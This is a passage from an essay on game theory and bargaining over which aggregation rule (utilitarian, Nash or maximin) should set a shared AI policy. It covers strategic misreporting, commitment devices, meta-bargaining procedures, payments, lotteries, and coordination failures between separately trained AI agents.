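| Nash | P2 | A: P2 is worth 2.5 and P3 is worth 2 | P1 | 4 |
| Nash | P2 | C: P2 is worth 2, not 3 | P3 | 1 |
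| Maximin | P3 | A: P2 and P3 are worth 0.5 each | P1 | 6 |
| Maximin | P3 | B: P3 is worth 2, not 4 | P2 | 1 |

Under every rule, either of the two parties that didn't get their favourite policy can get it by lying. The Nash rule is unaffected by the scale a party uses, but A and C can still change its choice by misreporting how much they prefer one policy to another. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example in which everyone values each item at 1 or 0, and one person can still raise their payoff under Nash bargaining from 1/2 to 11/20 with a false report.

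A party can also use the table to work out how small a lie would work. Under the utilitarian rule, C has to claim a value above 7 for P3, so 8 is enough. Without the table, C might claim 100 and lose all credibility.

### When everyone lies

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, work out what happens when several parties misreport to a rule that averages their reports. Suppose two parties each report a number from 0 to 10, and the group adopts the average. One wants 6 and the other wants 8, so honest reports would give 7. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report alone, the first reports 2 and the second reports 10, so the average is 6, as the first party wanted.

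Li and colleagues prove that if every party wants something different, all but at most one report an extreme value. If one party's report isn't extreme, the group ends up with exactly what that party wants. The parties don't need to know each other's true wishes, because they can take turns adjusting their reports to the latest ones they have seen. Li and colleagues find similar exaggeration when everyone reports at once without knowing what the others want, so keeping the other columns secret would not make the parties honest.

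The three-party example can end much the same way. Suppose reports must lie between 0.1 and 10 and a fair draw breaks ties. A reports 10 for P1 and 0.1 for the others, C reports the reverse, and B reports honestly. The sums are 14.1, 15.1 and 14.1, and the products are 4, 5 and 4, so the utilitarian and Nash rules both select P2. No party can do better by changing only its own report.

Under maximin, the same reports produce a three-way tie, and again no party can gain by changing only its own report. On average, the draw gives A about 6.67 and C about 2.67. A, which ranked maximin last when everyone reported honestly, now ranks it first, and C ranks it last. Other sets of reports may also be stable, and different limits could change the result. Misreporting can therefore keep a party from knowing where it will end up, even when the true table is public, because it may not be able to predict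 which reports the others will settle on.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises what economists have found about this in bargaining over goods. If everybody knows which bundles each person prefers, people can misreport only their attitude to risk. Under the Nash rule, each person does best by claiming as little risk aversion as possible, and if they are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

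If preferences are also private, there is no single best lie. Even so, Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) shows a regularity for a class of two-party rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. When the parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcomes are those of a competitive market in which both start with equal shares. Kıbrıs extended this result, under some conditions, to any number of parties and to every rule that is Pareto-optimal and leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement.

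If such a result held for AI policies, every rule on the list would lead to the same set of outcomes, so the parties could stop arguing about the rule and would argue instead about what each party starts with. But the result covers divisible goods and only some equilibria. A single policy that governs everyone is closer to a public good, and for public goods Kıbrıs needed stronger assumptions and found counterexamples without them.

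### Rules that make lying pointless

The parties could choose a strategy-proof rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in their setting a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it gives each party its favourite result from a menu determined by the other parties' reports. A party that can see the whole frontier then gains nothing by lying, because its own report can't change its menu.

In the first table, the parties could each name a favourite policy and run the middle one in the order P1, P2, P3. They would get P2, and neither A nor C could move the result towards its own favourite. They could also draw one party at random and run its favourite. If everyone reported honestly, A would then get about 6.67 on average, B 4.33 and C 2.67. Neither procedure depends on how much each party cares. All three can foresee which procedure they prefer, so A would choose the draw, while B and C would choose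 the middle policy.

Preventing manipulation can also reduce total welfare. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two training methods, one that maximises the sum of people's utilities and one that maximises the smallest. People can manipulate both. In the worst case, a single strategic person can make the sum-maximising method perform almost arbitrarily badly. But any strategy-proof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare, where k is the number of people, so a third when there are three.

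Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise that takes the median of people's estimated preferences. Under further assumptions, it is approximately strategy-proof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. Three tenants would be too few to benefit much from this.

### Where a real veil survives

For a single decision with a known frontier, a real veil requires that a party's chances of doing better under one rule or another balance, not just that its estimates be vague. The chances could balance if the rules are nearly tied for that party, or if it has a substantial chance of ending up with another party's preferences. Neither is likely for A in the first table.

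A veil is much more likely to remain when the rule also covers decisions whose results nobody has tabulated. Agreement over a series of decisions still requires that the later decisions outweigh the one the parties can already foresee, that places rotate fairly, and that a majority cannot grant exceptions.

The reason the later tables are unknown also matters. If they are unknown only because nobody has run the solver, one party can run it privately and learn the results while the others bargain as though everyone were ignorant. Parties who want to rely on that kind of ignorance have to commit to a rule before anyone computes the results. Their ignorance is more secure if the results depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as which of the three tenants will have the most urgent work in five years.

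## Reaching agreement when the results are known

A party that can foresee what it would get under every rule may still accept one that isn't its favorite, under the right arrangement. The parties could commit themselves before anyone computes the results, follow a procedure for bargaining over rules, or combine this decision with others. They could also pay each other, draw lots, or accept that they may not agree and limit the damage.

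### Committing before the solver runs

Suppose nobody has computed the table yet, and A, B and C each think they are equally likely to end up in any of its three places. The utilitarian rule is then worth 5 points on average to each of them, more than any other rule, so they can sign a contract to use it. The contract fails if anyone looks at the results before signing or backs out after seeing them.

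If A secretly runs the solver and learns that it has the top place, it can support the utilitarian rule like everyone else without lying. C would gain much less by looking. If it learned that it had the bottom place and asked for maximin, the others could infer its place, because only the party in the bottom place ranks maximin first. A and B would then each expect 7 points from the utilitarian rule, 5.5 from the Nash rule and 4 from maximin, and would prefer the utilitarian rule more strongly than before.

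The parties can make secret computation harder by disclosing their utilities only after they sign the agreement. Nobody can tell which policies the rules select without knowing everyone's utilities, so a party that wants to predict the result has to guess the others'. But a rough guess may be enough to end a party's neutrality, since a forecast only slightly better than chance can do so.

After the solver runs, B and C both prefer P2 to P1, B by 1 point and C by 2. If a majority can reopen the contract, a penalty of slightly more than 1 point for each party that votes to do so is enough to stop B, and C can't reopen it alone. If C can pay B for its vote, the penalty has to exceed 1.5 points each, because together they gain 3 points. Someone also has to collect the penalty, which is simple for three tenants with a contract under national law but much harder for three governments.

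The best-known proposal for such a commitment in AI is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues. It suggested that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits became extremely large, on the order of 1% of the world's economic output. Signing would cost a company little in expectation while such profits seemed unlikely, and no company could be sure that it would be the one to pay.

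No leading developer had publicly signed such a clause by the end of 2025. OpenAI had adopted something similar in 2019, when it limited its first outside investors to a return of 100 times their money and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the limit with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about 26%. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limit had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate the field. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit, reviewed the change and let it proceed. The commitment lasted while the profits it covered were hypothetical, and those with the power to enforce it accepted new terms once investors valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars.

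### Publishing less

The parties could instead let the solver run but publish only part of the results. For example, they could publish only whether each policy would give each party at least some minimum. A party that knows nothing else has no reason to prefer one policy over another if both give it the minimum or both fall short.

| Minimum | Passes for A | Passes for B | Passes for C | Only rule that nobody opposes |
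|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | P1 | None | None | Utilitarian |
| 4.5 | P1 and P2 | P2 | None | Nash |
| 3.5 | All | All | P3 | Maximin |

The parties reach unanimous agreement in every row, but whoever sets the minimum decides what they agree on. An official who had seen the full table could pick any of the three rules by setting the minimum. If the parties set the minimum themselves before the solver runs, they are again committing in advance and face the same temptations.

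In a stricter version, the parties choose a rule first, and the solver then reveals only the policy that rule selects. C would learn that it gets 1 point under P1 but not that P2 or P3 exists. It might still suspect that it could do better, and it could pay for a solver of its own.

### Claims that shrink

Game theorists have designed procedures for two parties who favour different rules, a subject they call meta-bargaining. Eric van Damme described the best-known one in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Each party names a bargaining solution and claims what that solution would give it. If the claims are incompatible, neither party may receive more than it has just claimed, and the parties apply their solutions again to the options that remain.

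Suppose two parties can have any utilities that add up to at most 12, but party 2 can never get more than 6. Both get zero if they disagree. The Nash rule gives each party 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best attainable utility, which is 12 for party 1 and 6 for party 2, so party 1 gets 8 and party 2 gets 4. Party 1 therefore names Kalai–Smorodinsky and party 2 names Nash.

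| Round | Most that party 1 may get | Party 1's claim | Party 2's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.86 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.86 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.19 | 6 |

The claims in the first round add up to 14, so the highest utility party 1 can get falls from 12 to 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives it only 6.86, which becomes its new limit, and its claim keeps falling towards 6. Party 2's claim stays the same because the Nash rule's choice doesn't change when options it did not choose are removed.

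Party 2 would get only 4 if it also named Kalai–Smorodinsky, so it gains 2 points by naming Nash. If both name Nash, neither can gain by switching. Van Damme proved a general version of this for two-party bargaining: among the solutions he allows, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every problem. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) point out in *Bargaining via Weber's law* that the result doesn't require the parties to accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most controversial condition John Nash used to justify his solution.

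The theorem covers only solutions that are Pareto-optimal, treat the parties symmetrically, and don't depend on the scale used for either party's utility. They must also be risk-sensitive, which means that a party never loses when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. The utilitarian rule and maximin don't qualify, because rescaling one party's utilities can change what either rule chooses. The theorem therefore settles disputes between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules but doesn't apply to the dispute between A, B and C.

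If they tried the procedure anyway, it would stall. A would claim 10 under the utilitarian rule, B would claim 5 under the Nash rule, and C would claim 4 under maximin. These claims are incompatible, but each is the most that the party could get from any of the three policies. Limiting the parties to their claims would therefore rule out none of the policies, and the second round would be the same as the first.

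The problem can arise with only two parties. Suppose they can have any nonnegative utilities such that party 1's utility plus twice party 2's is at most 12. Party 1 names the utilitarian rule and claims 12, which would leave nothing for party 2. Party 2 names the Nash rule and claims 3. Both repeat these claims in every later round, because limiting party 2's utility to 3 doesn't reduce what the utilitarian rule gives party 1. A utilitarian can therefore hold out indefinitely under this procedure, whereas a supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has to give way.

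The procedure can also waste utility. In the first two-party example, if party 1 names Nash and party 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky, they claim 6 and 4. The claims are compatible, so the parties get 10 points in total when 12 are available. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure fails Pareto-optimality in this way and proposed a modified one that leads to the same conclusions.

### Other procedures, other winners

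*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes the restrictions on what parties may name, so that any number of parties can name any bargaining solution. The procedure also justifies the Nash solution. A, B and C could therefore use something like it, although bargaining theory usually assumes that parties can use lotteries, which these three may not want to do. A would object because, if the procedure leads to the Nash solution, agreeing to use it means agreeing to P2.

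The economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure in 1988, and in his version only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repairs some flaws in Chun's procedure, including its failure to reach the Pareto frontier, and reaches the same conclusion. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure further, so that only the egalitarian solution, a close relative of maximin, is an equilibrium in every problem. In the example with 12 points, party 1 should recommend Chun's procedure, which gives it 8, and party 2 should recommend van Damme's.

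Small changes to a procedure can have the same effect. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, study two players who can revise their claims or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the players can't revise their claims at all, they reach the Nash solution, and if they can revise them freely, they reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Peitler designed a bargaining game that leads to the relative utilitarian solution, which adds up the parties' utilities after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

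In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), the first party proposes a set of options, and if the second party rejects it, the second must propose a set at least as large. The game leads to its own compromise solution and needs only the parties' preferences, not a utility scale. But the parties must agree on how to measure the size of a set, which could become another way to favour one of them.

Some procedures raise the parties' guaranteed minimum instead of lowering their claims. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, improve the disagreement point at every stage until it reaches the Pareto frontier. Saglam (2016), in *Iterated Kalai-Smorodinsky-Nash Compromise*, applies a similar idea to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The procedure first guarantees each party the smaller of the amounts that the two solutions would give it. In the example,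 that is 6 for party 1 and 4 for party 2. Two points are left, and each party could get both without taking the other below its guarantee, so both solutions divide them equally, giving party 1 a total of 7 and party 2 a total of 5.

But raising the minimum can reward extreme proposals. If party 1 could name a solution that gave it all 12 points, it would be guaranteed 6 points and the other party 0. Dividing the remaining 6 points equally would give party 1 a total of 9. Van Damme's procedure would not have rewarded party 1 for a larger first claim, as long as party 1 named one of the solutions his theorem admits.

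Saglam acknowledges that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be reconciled in infinitely many ways. He defends his own by arguing that it requires no information beyond what the two solutions contain. This is a reasonable argument for simplicity, but party 2 would still prefer a procedure that gives it 6.

Another way to look for a natural winner is to ask how people negotiate. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan base their model on Weber's law from psychology, which holds that people notice a change only when it is large enough relative to what they started with. If both parties notice very small changes, their offers converge on a weighted version of the Nash solution that favors the party who notices smaller ones. For example, if two people are dividing 12 points and one notices changes half as large as the other does, the more sensitive one gets 8 points and the other gets 4. The model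 can explain how people reached an agreement, but being less sensitive to small changes is a poor reason for a tenant to get less computing time.

The choice among procedures may matter less if their results are close. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, defines a distance between solutions and finds that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Raiffa solutions are strongly consistent with one another. He also finds problematic cases for the utilitarian solution. Parties who have already ruled out comparing their utilities may therefore have little left to argue about, but A, B and C disagree mainly about whether to compare them.

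### Decisions that balance out

An agreement on many unknown decisions depends on the parties being uncertain who will gain. If they can find several known decisions whose gains and losses balance, they can agree without that uncertainty.

Suppose A, B and C must make three decisions today, each with the payoffs in the first table, but with different parties in the top, middle and bottom places. If they choose P1 every time, the results are:

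| Decision | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 15 |

All three rules select P1 each time when applied to the bundle as a whole. This combination has a total of 45, which no other exceeds, and divides it equally, so no other combination has a larger product or leaves the worst-off party better off. The parties know that every rule would give them the same result, so they have nothing to argue about.

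The agreement weakens if the bundle isn't balanced. Suppose there are only two decisions, and A and C swap places between them while B stays in the middle. The utilitarian and Nash rules select P1 twice, which gives A and C 11 each and B 8. Maximin selects P2 twice, which gives A and C 9 each and B 10. B now supports maximin, and A and C oppose it.

Even a balanced bundle can fail if the parties carry out the decisions one at a time. A has its 10 points after the first decision and would then like to switch to P3, which gives it 4 points instead of 1 in the second. The parties can avoid this by carrying out all three decisions at once or by holding A's gains in trust. They also have to find suitable decisions to bundle, and parties that always have the same relative strength, such as a large tenant and two small ones, may not have any.

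### Payments

Payments can even out the results of a single decision, provided a point is worth the same to each party after it changes hands. P1 can then benefit everyone, because it produces 15 points to divide. If the parties would otherwise run P2, A can pay B slightly more than 1 point and C slightly more than 2 to accept P1, and still have almost 7 points instead of 6.

How much A has to pay depends on what would happen without the payments. Suppose the parties equally share any gain from switching to P1.

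| Rule in force without payments | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Nash | 6.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Maximin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The parties run P1 in every row, so they no longer disagree about the policy. But the rule now determines the payments, and A still does best under the utilitarian rule, B under the Nash rule and C under maximin. The difference between A's best and worst results falls from 6 points to 5, while C's rises from 3 to 4. Payments prevent the parties from choosing a policy with a smaller total, but they have little effect on which rule each party prefers.

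### Drawing lots among the rules

Drawing one of the three rules at random with equal chances amounts to adopting a randomly chosen party's favourite policy, so B and C would still vote for P2 instead, even though the draw looks fair.

The draw also gives B less than it could. A lottery that selects P1 with probability one in six and P2 otherwise gives A 6.67 and C 2.67, as the draw does, but gives B 4.83 instead of 4.33. Although each rule selects a policy on the frontier, a draw among the rules may be off the frontier once the parties allow lotteries over policies. They would do better to choose such a lottery directly, but they would need an aggregation rule to do so.

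Drawing lots is more useful when no option can win a vote. The second table had a majority cycle, in which each rule lost to another. An equal draw among its three policies gives A an average of about 7.67, B 4 and C 3. A and C prefer the draw to Q2. The draw ties with Q1 and with Q3, because in each case one party prefers the draw, another prefers the policy and the third is indifferent. So no single policy defeats the equal draw, but another lottery can. With chances of 25% for Q1, 65% for Q2 and 10% for Q3, A expects 7.95 and B 4.8, so both would vote for the change. Equal chances last only if the parties accept them as fair or forbid proposals for other odds.

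*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) explains when the case for a fair draw is stronger. In a symmetric problem, where any pair of payoffs is also available with the parties reversed, a fair coin toss gives both parties the same expected payoff, and every impartial standard recommends it. In an asymmetric problem, the standards can favor different options. Suppose the two options are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2). The utilitarian rule selects the first and the egalitarian rule selects the second. A fair coin toss between them is worth 3 to one party and 1.5 to the other. The product of these payoffs, 4.5, is the largest available, so tossing the coin amounts to following the Nash rule.

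### AI agents that follow different rules

The parties may never negotiate. Stastny and colleagues consider companies that train AI systems separately and then deploy them to deal with one another. If each company builds in a different idea of a fair agreement, the systems might fail to agree.

Some demands are easy to dismiss. If the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard favours the second, because swapping its payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both sides than (15, 10). Cases are difficult when each side's demand follows from a respectable principle.

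The 2021 experiments compared two kinds of game. Games of the first kind, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. Games of the second kind have several, and the players disagree about which is best. The simplest of these has two options, one with a larger total payoff and the other with a more equal split, and neither player gets anything unless both choose the same one. In a more complicated game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, some of which they can collect only together and others only alone. Collecting the joint coins produces the largest total payoff but benefits one player more.

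Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods. One is a form of tit-for-tat that trains an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish partners who defect. The other, LOLA, trains an agent to account for how its partner is learning, without an explicit welfare function. They paired agents from separate training runs. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In the other games, performance fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the grid game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner with a different idea of fairness for a defector and punished it.

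Giving an agent a list of several acceptable welfare functions helped. If its partner seemed to be following a different one, the agent picked again at random from its own list before considering punishment. In the simple game, pairs then came close to the Pareto frontier and failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

These experiments used small agents in simple games, several years before companies began to deploy agents based on large language models. Both players also knew each other's rewards and shared an accurate model of the game. The experiments show how separately trained systems can fail to agree, but they are weak evidence of how often current systems would.

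Flexibility also has a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts either of two rules ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. Suppose A and C each send an agent to choose between the utilitarian rule and maximin, and B accepts whatever they decide. Each agent can insist on its party's favourite or accept either rule. If both accept either rule, they settle on each half the time. The table gives A's payoff first and C's second.

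| | C's agent accepts either | C's agent insists on maximin |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent accepts either** | 7, 2.5 | 4, 4 |
| **A's agent insists on utilitarian** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by insisting if it thinks C is less than three sevenths (about 43%) likely to insist. C does better by insisting if it thinks A is less than 60% likely to insist. If A insists 60% of the time and C 43%, neither gains by changing, and they fail to agree about 26% of the time. A then expects about 5.7 points and C 1.6, each less than it would get if both accepted either rule.

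### A guaranteed minimum

The zeros in that table cause the problem, and the parties may be able to remove them without agreeing on a rule. In a safe Pareto improvement, each party commits to change how it acts if the others do too, in a way that leaves nobody worse off, whatever they would have done otherwise. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory. They could agree to a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

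Suppose the territory is worth 10 points, a war would cost each side 3, and country one would win with probability 70%. Fighting is worth 4 to country one and nothing to country two, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 7 and 3. But a lottery with equal chances, worth 5 to each, is also better than war for both. If country one accepts only the first lottery and country two only the second, they are back in the original dispute and may still fight. Macé and colleagues call this the selection problem.

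Macé and colleagues propose guaranteeing each party only as much as it would get from the Pareto-efficient outcome it likes least, which is 4 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. They show how to modify any bargaining strategy so that, if all the parties do this, each receives at least its guaranteed amount even when their demands are incompatible. They also show that each party has a reason to adopt the modification without knowing whether the others will. The parties don't need to agree on a bargaining solution, and C can't complain that the guarantee favours A's principle, since none of the three rules gives C less than 1.

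The result requires the parties to commit at the same time and verify each other's commitments, which AI systems might do by reading one another's source code. The parties must also know one another's possible strategies and payoffs, although Macé and colleagues expect that this requirement could be relaxed. Transparency has risks too, because a system could also use it to prove that it won't be flexible.

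Each agent must also treat its own commitment as negligible evidence about what the others will commit to, or ignore such evidence. This condition may be hard for AI systems to meet, because two agents built on the same model might reason the same way, and each could then learn a good deal about the other from its own choice.

The guarantee may also encourage the parties to insist. If A and C get 4 and 1 instead of nothing when both insist, neither can lose by insisting, and each sometimes gains. If both then always insist, they get 4 and 1 every time, which is worse than the 5.7 and 1.6 they expected when failure left them with nothing. Macé and colleagues assume that no party expects the others to bargain more aggressively because it has adopted the guarantee. They consider this assumption mild, and it is reasonable for a party deciding on its own, because the others commit at the same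 time and can't react. But parties who expect everybody to adopt the guarantee don't have this reason to hold back. The case for the guarantee is therefore strongest in conflicts where the parties would have insisted anyway and failure would be disastrous.

### Bargaining as a target for AI

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, argues that AI systems should follow a bargain among people's values because people disagree about how such systems should behave. He argues that two rival proposals fail to select attractive compromises when these are available. One would align AI with the decisions of a "moral parliament", whose members represent the moral views of the people affected. The other would have AI choose the option with the highest expected moral value, averaged over those views.

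Suppose 60% of people hold one moral view and 40% hold another. An AI system can follow the majority's view, worth 10 to the majority and 0 to the minority; follow the minority's view, worth 0 to the majority and 10 to the minority; or adopt a compromise worth 5.5 to each. In a majority vote between the majority's view and the compromise, the majority's view wins. It also wins under a weighted average, with 6 against 5.5 for the compromise. The Nash rule selects the compromise if both groups get 0 without agreement, because each of the other options gives one group 0, which makes the product of the two groups' gains 0.

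This argument is particularly strong for moral disagreement. A utilitarian and a defender of individual rights have no common unit for measuring how much is at stake for each, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't require one. The argument also explains why people who can't agree on values might accept a bargain as second best.

But a bargaining target doesn't settle the dispute over rules, because setting one requires choosing a bargaining solution. The choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky depends partly on whether options that nobody will choose should matter. If two groups can divide 12 points in any way, both rules give each group 6. If group two then loses every option worth more than 6 to it, the Nash rule still gives it 6, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it 4. Defenders of Kalai–Smorodinsky argue that a party should never lose when its possibilities improve, which Saglam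 lists among the conditions that distinguish the rule from Nash's. Group two can see that accepting this principle would leave it with 2 fewer points.

The groups also have to agree on a disagreement point. The majority might say that without a bargain it would outvote the minority, so the point should be 10 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The majority would then do worse under the compromise than with no agreement, so no bargain would be possible. The minority might reply that a bargain is meant to replace that kind of vote. Both positions are also moral claims about what people owe to those they disagree with, so a bargain over values can't treat them as neutral facts about the starting point.

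Stastny and colleagues suggest that researchers might train AI agents to deliberate together about the principles they use, such as the conditions that distinguish one bargaining solution from another. These agents might find arguments that persuade people who care about the principles for their own sake. But an agent told to get C as many points as possible would have no reason to be persuaded by an argument for the utilitarian rule.
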